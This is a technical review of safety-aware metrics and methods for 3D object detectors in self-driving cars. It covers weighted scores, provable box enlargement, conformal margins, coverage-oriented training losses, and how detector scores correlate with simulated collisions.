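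$$S_{obj} = 1 - \frac{16 w_0 + 4 w_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} w_i}{16 c_0 + 4 c_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} c_i}.$$

The factors of 16 and 4 prevent many good detections from outweighing one terrible miss. The paper sorts the objects in increasing order of weight, but its stated purpose requires the most dangerous first. Suppose a detector finds nine objects with a criticality of 0.5 and misses a tenth with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9. If detected objects add nothing to the numerator, the score is 0.35, compared with 0.84 without the extra factors.

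In the paper's main example, the ego vehicle approaches an intersection and is hit by a car from the left that its detector missed. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects. USC wouldn't reflect the danger either, because it only scores objects that have a matching box.

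Gamerdinger and colleagues then tested 159 simulated accident scenarios from the DeepAccident dataset. The mean F1 was 0.974, while the mean object score was 0.697 and the lowest object score was 0.019. These results show that F1 can be high when a critical object is missing. They don't show how often this happens with a real detector, because the researchers used a statistical model of a detector with artificial errors and chose only scenarios that end in a collision. The researchers also note that the safety and performance scores correspond in most scenarios.

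This score has the opposite weakness to USC. It counts a vehicle as detected if the IoU is at least 0.7. Box A is safe but has a lower IoU, so it counts as a missed car, while a box 0.75 m too far away has an IoU of 0.71 and counts as a correct detection.

### Should every object count the same?

Ceccarelli and Montecchi argue that counting every object equally makes no sense for a vehicle. If one car is heading straight for the ego vehicle and another is pulling away from it, they consider detecting the second completely irrelevant. Liao and colleagues argued in 2022 that all objects should count equally, because the vehicle should avoid hitting anything. EC-IoU also treats objects equally. It gives the centre of every object a weight of 1 because its purpose is to rank boxes around one object, not to rank the objects.

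These approaches conflict less than they appear to, because a tester can require the same quality of every box and still treat some failures as more urgent. Liao and colleagues themselves list time to collision as something to add. The actual disagreement is over whether a tester can know in advance which objects will matter.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi's weights assume constant velocities, but a car that is driving past can turn across the ego vehicle's path a second later. Volk and colleagues leave traffic lights out of their predictions because a driver might run a red light. Gamerdinger and colleagues treat a pedestrian as fully critical within a circle whose radius in metres is four times the pedestrian's speed in metres per second. The radius is 5 to 6 m at walking pace, but zero for a pedestrian who has stopped at the kerb. P-AP removes occluded objects, which carries a similar risk,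 for example with a child partly hidden behind a parked van.

Another objection to weighting errors by severity is that the weight can depend on the pedestrian's age. The pedestrian model in *EPSM* predicts a higher risk of death for older people, so the metric penalizes a detector more for missing an older pedestrian than for missing a younger one in the same place. This is accurate as a forecast of injuries, but a developer might not want to defend it as a rule about which pedestrians a car must detect.

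The evidence is mixed on whether weighting changes the choice of detector. Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three maxima. The weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations with a matching distance of 0.5 m, and in 1,425 with 4 m. Many of these changes involved near ties. In one setting, the best detector by ordinary AP led another by 0.837 to 0.835, but trailed it by 0.877 to 0.881 after weighting. Deng and colleagues report in their supplement that they found no change when they added distance weighting to IoU. In their data, how the error was measured mattered more than which objects counted.

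The case for weighting is stronger when a developer has to decide whether a detector is usable. When one of the nine detectors has to find nearly every car, its ordinary precision drops sharply because it also reports many cars that aren't there. Ceccarelli and Montecchi found settings in which weighted recall was at least 0.9 and weighted precision was still above 0.8, because most of the false detections and missed cars were in places where they mattered little.

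An average, weighted or not, should not be used to decide whether a detector passes, because good boxes can offset one with a fatal error. Relevance would be more useful for choosing which objects the detector must get right, with a generous margin for sudden changes of course. The tester could then require the box for each of those objects to meet the coverage rule.

### Where the pass mark comes from

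Hoss and colleagues observe that benchmarks typically rank algorithms without checking whether they meet safety-relevant pass criteria. Several of the measures here do contain limits, but these were chosen largely for reasons other than acceptable risk. P-AP's 0.5 m limit is a common kind of planner setting. SDE's 20 cm limit is twice the mean error of the annotated boxes. EC-IoU's threshold of 0.7 on TUMTraf is the one KITTI uses for ordinary IoU. The coverage rule's limit of zero has a clearer rationale, but probably no detector meets it for every object.

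Another option is to compare detectors with human drivers. According to Liao and colleagues, Mori and Peters's *SHARD* (2024) adapts evaluation protocols for safety and proposes pass-or-fail criteria inspired by human perception. Society already accepts human drivers, so how well they perceive the road could serve as a minimum standard for detectors.

A standard based on human drivers is harder to apply to boxes. Drivers don't report distances in metres or draw boxes around trucks, so a tester has to translate their performance into a limit on box errors. The standard also depends on which drivers it uses, since an alert driver in daylight notices far more than a tired one at night. Matching people on average wouldn't be enough if the detector failed where people don't. For example, a driver may misjudge the distance to a truck by several metres and still never mistake its rear corner for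 open road.

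## Ways to make a detector meet the requirement

Accuracy alone won't make a detector meet the coverage rule. If its distance errors fall evenly on both sides, about half of its boxes are too far away, however small the errors are. A developer has to push the errors towards underestimating distance, either by changing the boxes after the detector produces them or by changing how the detector learns.

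### Enlarging every box by a proven factor

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, asked how much a box must grow to guarantee that it covers its object, if the developer knows only that its IoU with the object is at least $\alpha$. They considered upright rectangles in the camera image and multiplied each box's width and height by the same factor $k$, keeping its centre fixed.

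In the worst case, the box lies inside the object, is just as tall, and shares one side edge with it. If the object is $l$ wide, a box with an IoU of $\alpha$ is $\alpha l$ wide, and the uncovered strip of $(1-\alpha)l$ is all on one side. The box's half-width has to grow by that whole strip:

$$k = \frac{\alpha l/2 + (1-\alpha)l}{\alpha l/2} = \frac{2}{\alpha} - 1.$$

This gives a factor of 3 for an IoU of 0.5 and 1.22 for 0.9. The factor is so large because half of the growth is in the wrong direction. A box 1 m wide on the left half of a 2 m wide car has to become 3 m wide to cover the car, and 1 m of that extends past the car's left side.

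The proof that no case is worse starts from the overlap between the box and the object, which makes up at least $\alpha$ of the object's area. If the object is $r_x$ times as wide as the overlap and $r_y$ times as tall, then $r_x r_y \le 1/\alpha$. Neither ratio can be below 1, so neither can exceed $1/\alpha$, and the overlap never has to grow by more than the factor above to cover the object. The predicted box contains the overlap, and still does after both grow by the same factor, so the enlarged box also covers the object.

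A developer can also use the formula in reverse to find the minimum IoU. If the planner works with boxes enlarged to 1.5 times their size, every box needs an IoU of at least $2/(1 + 1.5) = 0.8$.

The drawback is that correct boxes grow too. With a factor of 3, a perfect 2 m box for a car in the next lane becomes 6 m wide. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the box reaches within half a metre of the ego vehicle's centre line, and the planner would brake for a car it could safely pass.

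The box needs to grow less if the planner keeps its own clearance. With a buffer $X$ on each side and a largest possible object width $W$, Schuster and colleagues reduce the factor to $2/\alpha - 1 - 2X/W$. $W$ has to cover a car's full diagonal, because the car may be standing at an angle. They take the largest legal car in Germany as 7 m by 2.5 m, which makes $W$ 7.43 m, so a half-metre buffer lowers the factor only from 3 to 2.87. A factor of 2.73 would be enough, because the box that needs to triple is only half as wide as the object, so the same buffer is twice as large a share of its width.

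Schuster and colleagues also measured how much enlargement a detector needed. They ran YOLOv5s, a small image detector, on pictures from the CARLA driving simulator and recorded the enlargement factor for each car's width.

| IoU at least | Proven factor | Largest measured | Mean measured | Mean plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.08 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
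| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

Most boxes needed almost no enlargement, which makes a measured factor an attractive alternative. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) proposed this, in its simplest form by storing the largest ratio found in the training data and applying it to every box on the road. But the bad cases in the table are rare and extreme. For an IoU of at least 0.5, one car needed a factor of 2.26, which is ten standard deviations above the mean. Without assumptions about the distribution, a factor set six standard deviations above the mean only ensures that fewer than 2.8% of boxes need more. The measurements also come from the images the detector trained on, where its boxes are probably better than they would be on new ones.

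The enlargement factor is proven to work only if the IoU never falls below $\alpha$, and nobody can check that on the road. Enlargement also does not help when the detector misses an object, because there is no box to enlarge.

The order of the processing steps can also break a guarantee. Detectors usually produce several overlapping candidate boxes for an object, and a routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and deletes its neighbours. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) enlarges the boxes before choosing among them, and uses a different routine to choose because non-maximum suppression could delete the one box certain to contain the object. Schuster and colleagues enlarge only the boxes that non-maximum suppression keeps, which avoids the problem as long as the kept box has the required IoU.

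### From the image to the road

Enlarging a box in the image does nothing about its distance, and Schuster and colleagues left 3D boxes for later work.

The argument extends to a 3D box with the right heading, because the third ratio can't be below 1 either, so it only tightens the limit on the other two. Box B is 1 m too far away and has an IoU of 0.64, so its enlargement factor is 2.14. After enlargement it begins at 18.4 m instead of 21 m, so it covers the car's rear face at 20 m. The same enlargement would make a correct box for this car begin 2.6 m too near and stick out 1.1 m on each side.

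The formula can fail when the box has a heading error. For example, suppose the truck is 10 m long and 2.5 m wide, and its box is the same length but only 1.75 m wide. The box starts flush with the truck's left side and is then turned 5 degrees about its own centre. Seen from above, the IoU is 0.63, and the formula gives a factor of 2.19. Covering the truck's farthest corner requires a factor of 2.35, so the enlarged box leaves about 14 cm of that corner exposed. A proven factor for 3D boxes therefore requires a limit on the heading error as well as on the IoU.

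### Setting a margin from measured errors

Conformal prediction guarantees a success rate rather than covering the worst case. *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees* (De Grancey, Adam and colleagues, 2022) applies it to boxes around pedestrians. The developer chooses how often the corrected boxes may fail, measures the detector's errors on labelled data that it was not trained on, and adds a margin to the boxes just large enough to achieve that rate.

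Suppose a developer wants to avoid overestimating the distance for at least 90% of objects, and has 19 held-out objects. For each one, the developer subtracts the true distance of the nearest point from the predicted distance. In order, the errors in metres are

−1.2, −0.9, −0.7, −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 2.1.

With $n$ objects and an accepted failure rate $\varepsilon$, the margin is the error at rank

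$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, and the 18th error is 0.9 m. From then on, the software moves every box 0.9 m nearer.

This works because a new object of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ordering, and 18 of those places are at or below the 18th error. The method needs no assumption about how the detector works or how its errors are distributed. The formula uses $n + 1$ instead of $n$ to count the new object.

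Higher rates require larger margins and many more objects. For 95%, the margin is the largest error, 2.1 m. For 99%, the margin would have to be the 20th of 19 errors, so there is no finite margin. A developer needs at least 99 objects for a rate of 99% and 9,999 for 99.99%. With exactly that many, the largest error is the margin for every box.

Several coordinates of a box can be wrong at once. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) allows each of the four coordinates of an image box a quarter of the total failure rate. For 90% of boxes to be right, each coordinate then has to be right 97.5% of the time. This is safe however the errors are related, but it makes the margins larger than necessary when the coordinates tend to be wrong together. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Cyusa Mukama, 2024) gets smaller regions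 by modelling how the errors depend on each other.

The coverage rule would allow a simpler solution. For each object, a tester could record one number, the smallest enlargement that makes its box pass all three conditions, and set the margin from those numbers. The tester would not have to divide anything among coordinates, and a box that is already safe would need no enlargement, even if it is inaccurate.

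A fixed margin is also the same for easy and hard objects. Two metres may be reasonable for a distant truck seen by a camera, but it is a lot for a pedestrian 5 m away. Ries and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by the detector's uncertainty estimate for each box. On three driving datasets, this raised the IoU of the resulting boxes by up to 19% without lowering the success rate. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes a method that learns the adjustment from features such as box size and position. This cut the interval width from 102 to 51 pixels at the same 90% rate.

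*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) uses a detector that predicts a mean and a variance for the centre and dimensions of each 3D box. A larger variance, meaning more uncertainty, leads to a larger safety envelope. But the predicted variance can be too small, so without a calibration step like the one above, nothing ensures that the envelope covers the object at any particular rate.

### What a 90% rate leaves open

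In the example, the object with an error of 2.1 m is still placed 1.2 m too far away after the correction. With that remaining error, the car in the braking example would hit the object at 2.3 m/s. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns the share of objects covered and not the size of the errors for the rest.

The failures can also be concentrated in one group. If 900 of 1,000 objects are cars and 100 are cyclists, covering 95% of the cars and 45% of the cyclists gives exactly 90% overall. Setting a separate margin for each class fixes this imbalance between classes, and Ries and colleagues found that it improved coverage with hardly any loss of precision. But cyclists may still be covered less often at night than by day, and the developer can't keep dividing the data indefinitely. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that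 separate guarantees become uninformative when a subset holds few data points.

Even the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The 19 objects may happen to be easy ones, and a margin set this way has about an 8% chance of covering less than 80% of future objects. With 999 calibration objects, the true rate would usually be within two percentage points of 90%. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) inflates an ellipsoid around each obstacle until it contains all of the obstacle's true points. It uses a stricter guarantee, which applies to the calibration set actually collected.

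All this assumes that the calibration data and the objects on the road are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A margin set in dry weather may be too small in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews conformal methods for detection and finds that all of them assume this. The one it found for adverse driving conditions reports only overall coverage, not coverage for each condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* selects a threshold for a lidar-based 3D detector under one condition and checks whether the threshold still meets its error limit under another.

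A truck that the car follows for a minute appears in hundreds of consecutive frames with nearly the same error, so those frames give the developer little more information than one would. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026), which certifies the clearance of planned paths, therefore treats a whole drive as one calibration example and uses the worst value from that drive. If a developer did the same for boxes, a rate of 99.99% would require 9,999 drives instead of 9,999 objects.

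Another gap comes from matching, because the tester has to pair a prediction with an object before measuring the error. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) treats this pairing as part of the method because the guarantee depends on it. If the tester pairs boxes only when their centres are within 2 m, a box placed 3 m too far away never enters the calibration data, and the margin is too small for the errors that matter most. Missed objects are also left out in this way. Cyusa Mukama lists this as a limitation, and according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, the intervals in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) also hold only for objects detected above a fixed confidence.

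*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) avoids several of these problems in robot navigation by counting environments instead of boxes. For each calibration environment, the developer finds the smallest inflation that makes the predicted boxes enclose every true box from every viewing position in a fixed set. The usual ranking then gives one inflation for all environments. If the true boxes are enclosed in 95% of new environments, and the planner never hits anything inside a box, then the robot collides in at most 5% of environments, which is the kind of bound on collisions that a safety engineer wants.

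It also often inflates boxes more than necessary, because the worst object seen from the worst position determines the inflation for the whole environment. In a narrow street, inflated boxes can easily block the only route. According to *KEPT* (2026), some planners then switch to a lower confidence level that leaves a path open, and others relax the limits or turn them into a penalty. The region the robot avoids is then no longer the calibrated one, so the guarantee no longer holds in tight spaces, where a wrong box is most likely to cause a collision. A car could instead stop and wait, which keeps the guarantee but blocks the road.

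### Training the detector to cover more

The remaining route is to change the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Detectors often learn box coordinates with SmoothL1, a loss that grows with the size of each error and ignores its direction. In 2024, Liao and colleagues added a loss based on coverage in three dimensions:

$$L_{\mathrm{IoGT}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(P \cap G)}{\mathrm{Vol}(G)}.$$

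This loss can't work by itself. It is zero for any box that contains the object, whether the box is 10 cm too long or as big as a house, so training has no reason to shrink an oversized box. It is also constant at 1 for a box that doesn't touch the object, and therefore gives no hint about which way to move it. Liao and colleagues mixed it with SmoothL1:

$$L = 0.8\, L_{\mathrm{SmoothL1}} + 0.2\, L_{\mathrm{IoGT}}.$$

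The SmoothL1 loss moves a misplaced box towards the object and penalizes excess size. The coverage term shifts the result towards boxes that are slightly too large.

The coverage loss does not favour boxes that are too near over boxes that are too far. Box A is 1 m too near and misses the farthest metre of the car, while box B is 1 m too far and misses the nearest metre. Each covers 3.5 m of the car's 4.5 m, so both have a coverage loss of 0.22, but the USC score is perfect for A and only 0.86 for B. The loss is lowest when the box contains the whole object, which the coverage rule doesn't require.

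Liao and colleagues tried the mixed loss on PGD, the camera detector with a lower mAUSC near the car than its less accurate predecessor. They ran five training sessions with the mixed loss and five with SmoothL1 alone to separate the effect of the new loss from that of extra training. The last three columns give the average USC score for each class, and all figures are percentages.

| PGD | NDS | mAUSC | Pedestrians | Cars | Trucks |
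|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 50.76 | 75.35 | 72.8 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| more training, SmoothL1 | 50.68 | 75.69 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 79.4 |
| more training, mixed loss | 50.88 | 78.54 | 73.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |

The mAUSC rose by 3.2 points, of which extra training alone accounts for only 0.3. NDS hardly changed, so the detector's coverage improved without a loss of accuracy.

The gains in the last three columns are smaller, at 0.4 points for pedestrians and 0.2 each for cars and trucks. If all ten nuScenes classes counted, the other seven must have gained about 4.4 points on average to produce the overall gain. Extra training with the old loss changed the results for cars and trucks by 0.7 and 0.9 points, so a gain of 0.2 could easily be chance. The new loss seems to have helped mainly with classes that the table leaves out, which may include cones and barriers as well as buses and motorcycles.

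The EC-IoU loss, which gives more weight to the near parts of an object, doesn't have the problem with oversized boxes, because Liao and colleagues prove that only a perfect box gets the full score. It also favours nearer boxes when the distance is uncertain. Suppose a camera image fits a car at 20 m and a car at 21 m equally well. Either prediction has the same expected score with ordinary IoU, but with EC-IoU and an exponent of 2, predicting 20 m scores 0.83 on average and predicting 21 m scores 0.80.

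In 2026, Liao and colleagues used this loss on the detectors PGD and PETR. They trained each detector for 12 epochs (passes through the training data), then for 6 more with either the original loss or the EC-IoU loss, and averaged the results of three runs with each loss. The table gives NDS-USC in percent.

| Detector | Original loss | EC-IoU, exponent 2 | EC-IoU, exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 64.19 | 65.28 | 65.36 |
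| PETR | 64.10 | 64.68 | 64.79 |

Ordinary accuracy also improved with the larger exponent. PGD's mAP rose from 46.86% to 47.62%, and PETR's NDS rose from 52.07% to 52.52%. Developers have little reason not to try the new loss, which requires 16 to 18 hours of extra training on four GPUs and no extra computation once the car is on the road.

### How much the training gains are worth

PGD improves by 1.17 points and PETR by 0.69, but these gains are hard to judge on their own. About a third of PETR's gain comes from the accuracy half of the score, and the rest corresponds to a rise in mAUSC from about 76.1% to 77.1%.

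For a car straight ahead, USC is roughly the cube of the ratio of true to predicted distance, so gains in USC can be converted to metres. If every error were an overestimate of the distance to an object at 20 m, PETR's improvement would be equivalent to reducing the overestimate from 1.90 m to 1.81 m, and the larger gain with the mixed loss in 2024 would be equivalent to reducing it from 1.98 m to 1.68 m. In the braking example, the larger gain lowers the impact speed from 3.8 to 3.3 m/s, which is useful, but the car still hits the obstacle.

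Real errors are a mixture, so these figures only indicate the scale. An average gain could come from a few terrible boxes becoming acceptable, which would prevent collisions, or from thousands of harmless boxes improving by a centimetre. The published averages don't distinguish between these cases. They also don't include the spread between runs, so it is unclear how much of a gain under one point is due to chance. Liao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the improvement "might be marginal", but argued that small differences can matter in critical situations. A more useful result would be the share of boxes that overestimate the distance by more than the planner's margin, before and after training.

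Training also doesn't guarantee that any given box will meet the requirement, so Liao and colleagues suggest enlarging the boxes afterwards. The combination makes sense, but better training won't necessarily make the final boxes smaller. The conformal margin depends on the errors near the chosen rank, which can stay the same even when the average error improves. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes two models that needed about the same margin, but one predicted larger boxes to begin with, so its final boxes were much larger. A detector trained with the IoGT loss could have this problem, because the loss encourages large boxes.

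A developer who combines the methods has to set the margin last, because any further training changes the errors the margin is based on. Even an update that improves the average score requires a new calibration.

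## Whether higher scores go with fewer collisions

Training a detector for a higher USC score is useful only if cars using higher-scoring detectors have fewer collisions. Liao and colleagues tested this in 2024 by running their detectors in a simulated car and counting collisions. Other researchers have run larger tests, but of other scores.

### Twelve detectors in a car park

The simulated car parks itself by following a fixed path from a hand-off zone to a parking space, and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. If the detector reports an object within braking range, the car brakes as hard as it can. It never steers around anything, so whether it hits the pedestrian depends mainly on the detector. Liao and colleagues varied the type of pedestrian, the walking speed, the moment of crossing and the lighting.

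They ran 100 simulations with each of twelve camera detectors and correlated the collision rates with four scores. A correlation of 1 (ignoring the sign) means that the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. With only $n = 12$ points, an observed correlation $r$ is compatible with a wide range of true values. A standard approximation for the 95% interval is

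$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

| Score | Correlation with collision rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that NDS-USC is the best of the four indicators of system safety. They sensibly explain that the placement of the box mattered in most runs, because the detector found the pedestrian, but that in some runs it missed the pedestrian, which mAUSC does not count.

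The correlations support a weaker conclusion. The gap between NDS and mAUSC is far too small to show that either tracks collision rates more closely. NDS-USC may track them more closely than mAP does. The overlap of their intervals doesn't rule this out, because both correlations use the same collision rates. Checking would require the twelve individual results, but the paper gives only the correlations.

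The intervals also depend on treating the twelve detectors as independent. Ten are the retrained copies of PGD described earlier, five with the old loss and five with the mixed loss. The other two are the untuned baselines, presumably PGD itself and FCOS3D. If the twelve counted as only four independent detectors, the interval for NDS-USC would run from about −0.3 to nearly 1. The right number is between four and twelve, because copies trained with the same loss are similar but not identical.

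The two groups of retrained detectors had almost the same average NDS, so much of the spread in NDS may come from FCOS3D alone. A single point far from a cluster can produce a high overall correlation regardless of the correlation within the cluster.

The mAUSC result is also odd, because most of the mixed loss's gain in mAUSC came from classes other than pedestrians, but the simulation tests braking only for a pedestrian. Perhaps the mixed loss made the detectors better at locating simulated pedestrians than the nuScenes figures suggest. Or mAUSC may mainly reflect which detectors were trained with the mixed loss, and those did better for some other reason. A correlation with the pedestrian score alone would have been more informative.

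### Turning the correlation into a number of crashes

In 2026, Liao and colleagues used these results to estimate how many crashes roadside sensors could prevent at an intersection. They assumed 5.48 collisions a year in traffic that includes self-driving cars. On mAP with EC-IoU matching, the cooperative detector with cameras and lidar scores 7.5 points higher than its vehicle-only counterpart. They converted those points into collisions with

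$$\Delta\mathrm{Col} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{Col}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{mAP}}}\,\Delta\mathrm{mAP} = -0.8 \times \frac{\sqrt{5.48}}{5} \times 7.5 \approx -2.81,$$

which leaves 2.67 collisions a year. The −0.8 is a cautious reading of the parking results, and the 5 is a typical spread of benchmark scores. The square root is the amount by which a yearly count of 5.48 fluctuates by chance.

That last term makes the estimate invalid, because chance variation from year to year has nothing to do with the detector. The result also depends on the length of the counting period. The same intersection has 0.46 collisions a month with a chance fluctuation of 0.68, so the formula removes 0.81 collisions and leaves a negative number. Liao and colleagues call the analysis an initial estimate that rests on strong assumptions. But better inputs alone wouldn't fix it, because a correlation measures how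 closely two quantities move together and doesn't show how many fewer collisions go with each extra point of score.

### Asking the planner instead

None of the four scores in the parking test depends on what the planner will do with the detector's boxes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed running a planner twice, once on the true boxes and once on the detector's, and comparing the two plans.

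Their planner is a neural network that they trained on 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories. It takes a map and the last two seconds of boxes. For each quarter of a second over the next four seconds, it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30 cm square around it. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability of square $x$ at time $t$ with the true boxes, and $q_t(x)$ the probability with the detector's boxes, the score is

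$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x p_t(x) \ln \frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}.$$

PKL (planning KL-divergence) is zero for a perfect detector and grows as the plan based on the detections diverges from the plan based on the actual objects. Missing a car in a nearby car park barely changes it, but detecting a nonexistent object right in front of the ego vehicle raises it a lot. The calculation covers four seconds and assumes that nobody in the scene reacts to anybody else during that time.

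To check PKL against human judgement, Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of faulty detection sets on which PKL and NDS disagreed, and asked which set was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 answers. These answers are opinions rather than crash data, and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

PKL measures how much the plan changes, and a harmless change can be as large as a fatal one. For example, suppose a planner chooses only between stopping and driving on. With the true boxes, it gives stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misplaces a pedestrian and that probability drops to 10%, PKL is $0.9 \ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$. PKL is also 1.76 if the road is clear and a false detection raises the probability of stopping from 10% to 90%, although this error only annoys the passengers, while the first could kill someone.

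Li and Yang (2023) make a similar objection in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*. They argue that a long detour around a misplaced cone may do no harm, while a slight one may end with the car hitting the cone. Their alternative, TIP, uses the costs the planner assigns to its options to measure how much a detection error reduces the advantage of the right action over the others.

In one example, a car travelling at 14 m/s brakes gently and needs about 30 m to stop. TIP rates missing an obstacle 30 m ahead as the worst error, because the car would hit a closer one even if the detector found it, whereas PKL rates missing the closest obstacle as the worst. When ten drivers judged 258 pairs of scenarios, they agreed with TIP over PKL in 61% of cases and with TIP over NDS in 82%.

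But TIP doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of 100 and braking hard carries a penalty of 5. If the pedestrian is in the road and the detector places them on the pavement, braking is actually better by 95 but driving on looks better by 5, so the error shifts the comparison by 100. If the pedestrian is on the pavement and the detector places them in the road, driving on is actually better by 5 but braking looks better by 95, which is also a shift of 100. TIP therefore gives both errors the same score, even though the wrong decision adds a penalty of 95 in the first case and 5 in the second.

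Li and Yang point out that planner-based scores also apply only to the planner used to compute them. A company that sells detectors to several carmakers would need a separate set of scores for each carmaker.

### Sixteen detectors in city traffic

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared both kinds of score with driving in the CARLA simulator. They trained eight lidar detectors and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave them sixteen. They tested each of the sixteen on 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic, with the same tracker and planner every time. The simulator gave the car its lane and the state of the traffic lights, so the detector only had to find other road users.

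They tested two simpler measures of the same kind as PKL, not PKL itself. One is the average distance between the path planned with the true boxes and the path planned with the detected ones, and the other is the distance between the end points of those two paths. The driving score in the table combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

| Detector score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
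|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average precision, weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Average distance between plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

NDS did best in both columns, and the planner-based measures were clearly worse at predicting collisions. They share PKL's weakness of counting a needless one-metre swerve the same as a missing one. But sixteen detectors are too few to be sure of the ranking. The rough interval for the correlation with collisions is 0.75 to 0.97 for NDS and 0.44 to 0.92 for the average distance between plans. Schreier and colleagues warn only against relying on planner-based scores alone, and note that another planner might give different results.

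Schreier and colleagues' most interesting result for the coverage rule, which isn't in the table, is that average precision's correlation with collisions rose to 0.955 when they gave nearby objects more weight. That is higher than the 0.925 for NDS-USC in the car park, although the two tests aren't comparable. This version of average precision ignores whether a box is too near or too far. The researchers suspect that many collisions happened because the detector missed a road user directly in front of the car. Lidar measures distance well, so overestimates may have been too small to matter much here. They didn't include USC in the comparison, so we don't know whether it would have added anything.

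Two features of the study's design probably made the correlations higher than a developer would see. First, half of the detectors had only half the training, and almost any sensible score separates half-trained detectors from fully trained ones. Developers more often have to choose between two good detectors. Second, the researchers calculated the scores from the same drives in which they counted the collisions, whereas a developer would use a separate dataset.

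Even so, this is the best evidence that ordinary scores are useful for rough comparisons. Calculating them also takes only about four minutes per detector, while driving the routes takes three days on one graphics card.

### Errors added on purpose

Correlations between detectors can't isolate one kind of error, because a better detector usually misses fewer objects and also places them better. Tanaka and colleagues avoided this in their nuPlan experiments by adding one error at a time to perfect boxes. Besides shifting boxes, as described earlier, they rotated every box, which leaves its centre in place:

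| Heading error | mAP | P-mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100.0 | 0.9277 |
| 7.5° | 100 | 91.1 | 0.8539 |
| 15° | 100 | 78.5 | 0.7976 |
| 30° | 100 | 60.2 | 0.7183 |
| 45° | 100 | 49.7 | 0.6544 |

Centre-based mAP did not change when the driving score fell, but P-mAP, a planning-aware version of mAP, fell with it. A heading error of 7.5 degrees harmed driving about as much as placing every nearby object 0.6 m too far away.

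In CARLA, by contrast, weighting average precision by heading made it slightly worse at predicting collisions. The two findings may be compatible. The weighting used in CARLA gives no credit to a box with its front and back swapped, even though that box covers the right piece of road. It gives nearly full credit to a box that is 15 degrees off, which leaves corners of the object uncovered.

Delaying the boxes by half a second lowered the driving score less than might be expected, to 0.8978. mAP again stayed at 100, but a second score from Tanaka and colleagues, which compares each box with the object's position when the detector finishes, fell to 78.2.

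P-mAP did less well in the tests with shifted boxes:

| Boxes shifted by 0.6 m | P-mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| within 20 m, nearer | 76.6 | 0.9354 |
| within 20 m, farther | 24.7 | 0.8578 |
| beyond 20 m, nearer | 79.2 | 0.9310 |
| beyond 20 m, farther | 25.0 | 0.9248 |

P-mAP correctly fell in the second row, the dangerous case, but it fell just as far in the last row, where the driving hardly suffered. Across these four tests and the one without errors, the correlation with the driving score is 0.64 for P-mAP and 0.04 for mAP, but five points are too few for either figure to be reliable. The 0.6 m shift also favoured P-mAP because it is just beyond the 0.5 m at which P-mAP rejects a box, so a shift of 0.4 m would have been a harder test.

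These experiments are the clearest support for the direction-dependent part of the coverage rule, because only the direction of the error changed between the first two rows. They also show that the rule is too strict for distant objects, at least with this planner.

### Planned collisions in recorded scenes

The largest headline figure comes from SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that plans a path from camera images but still produces boxes as an intermediate step. In 2026, Liao and colleagues added the EC-IoU loss to the training of its detection part and changed nothing else. The figures are percentages averaged over ten training runs.

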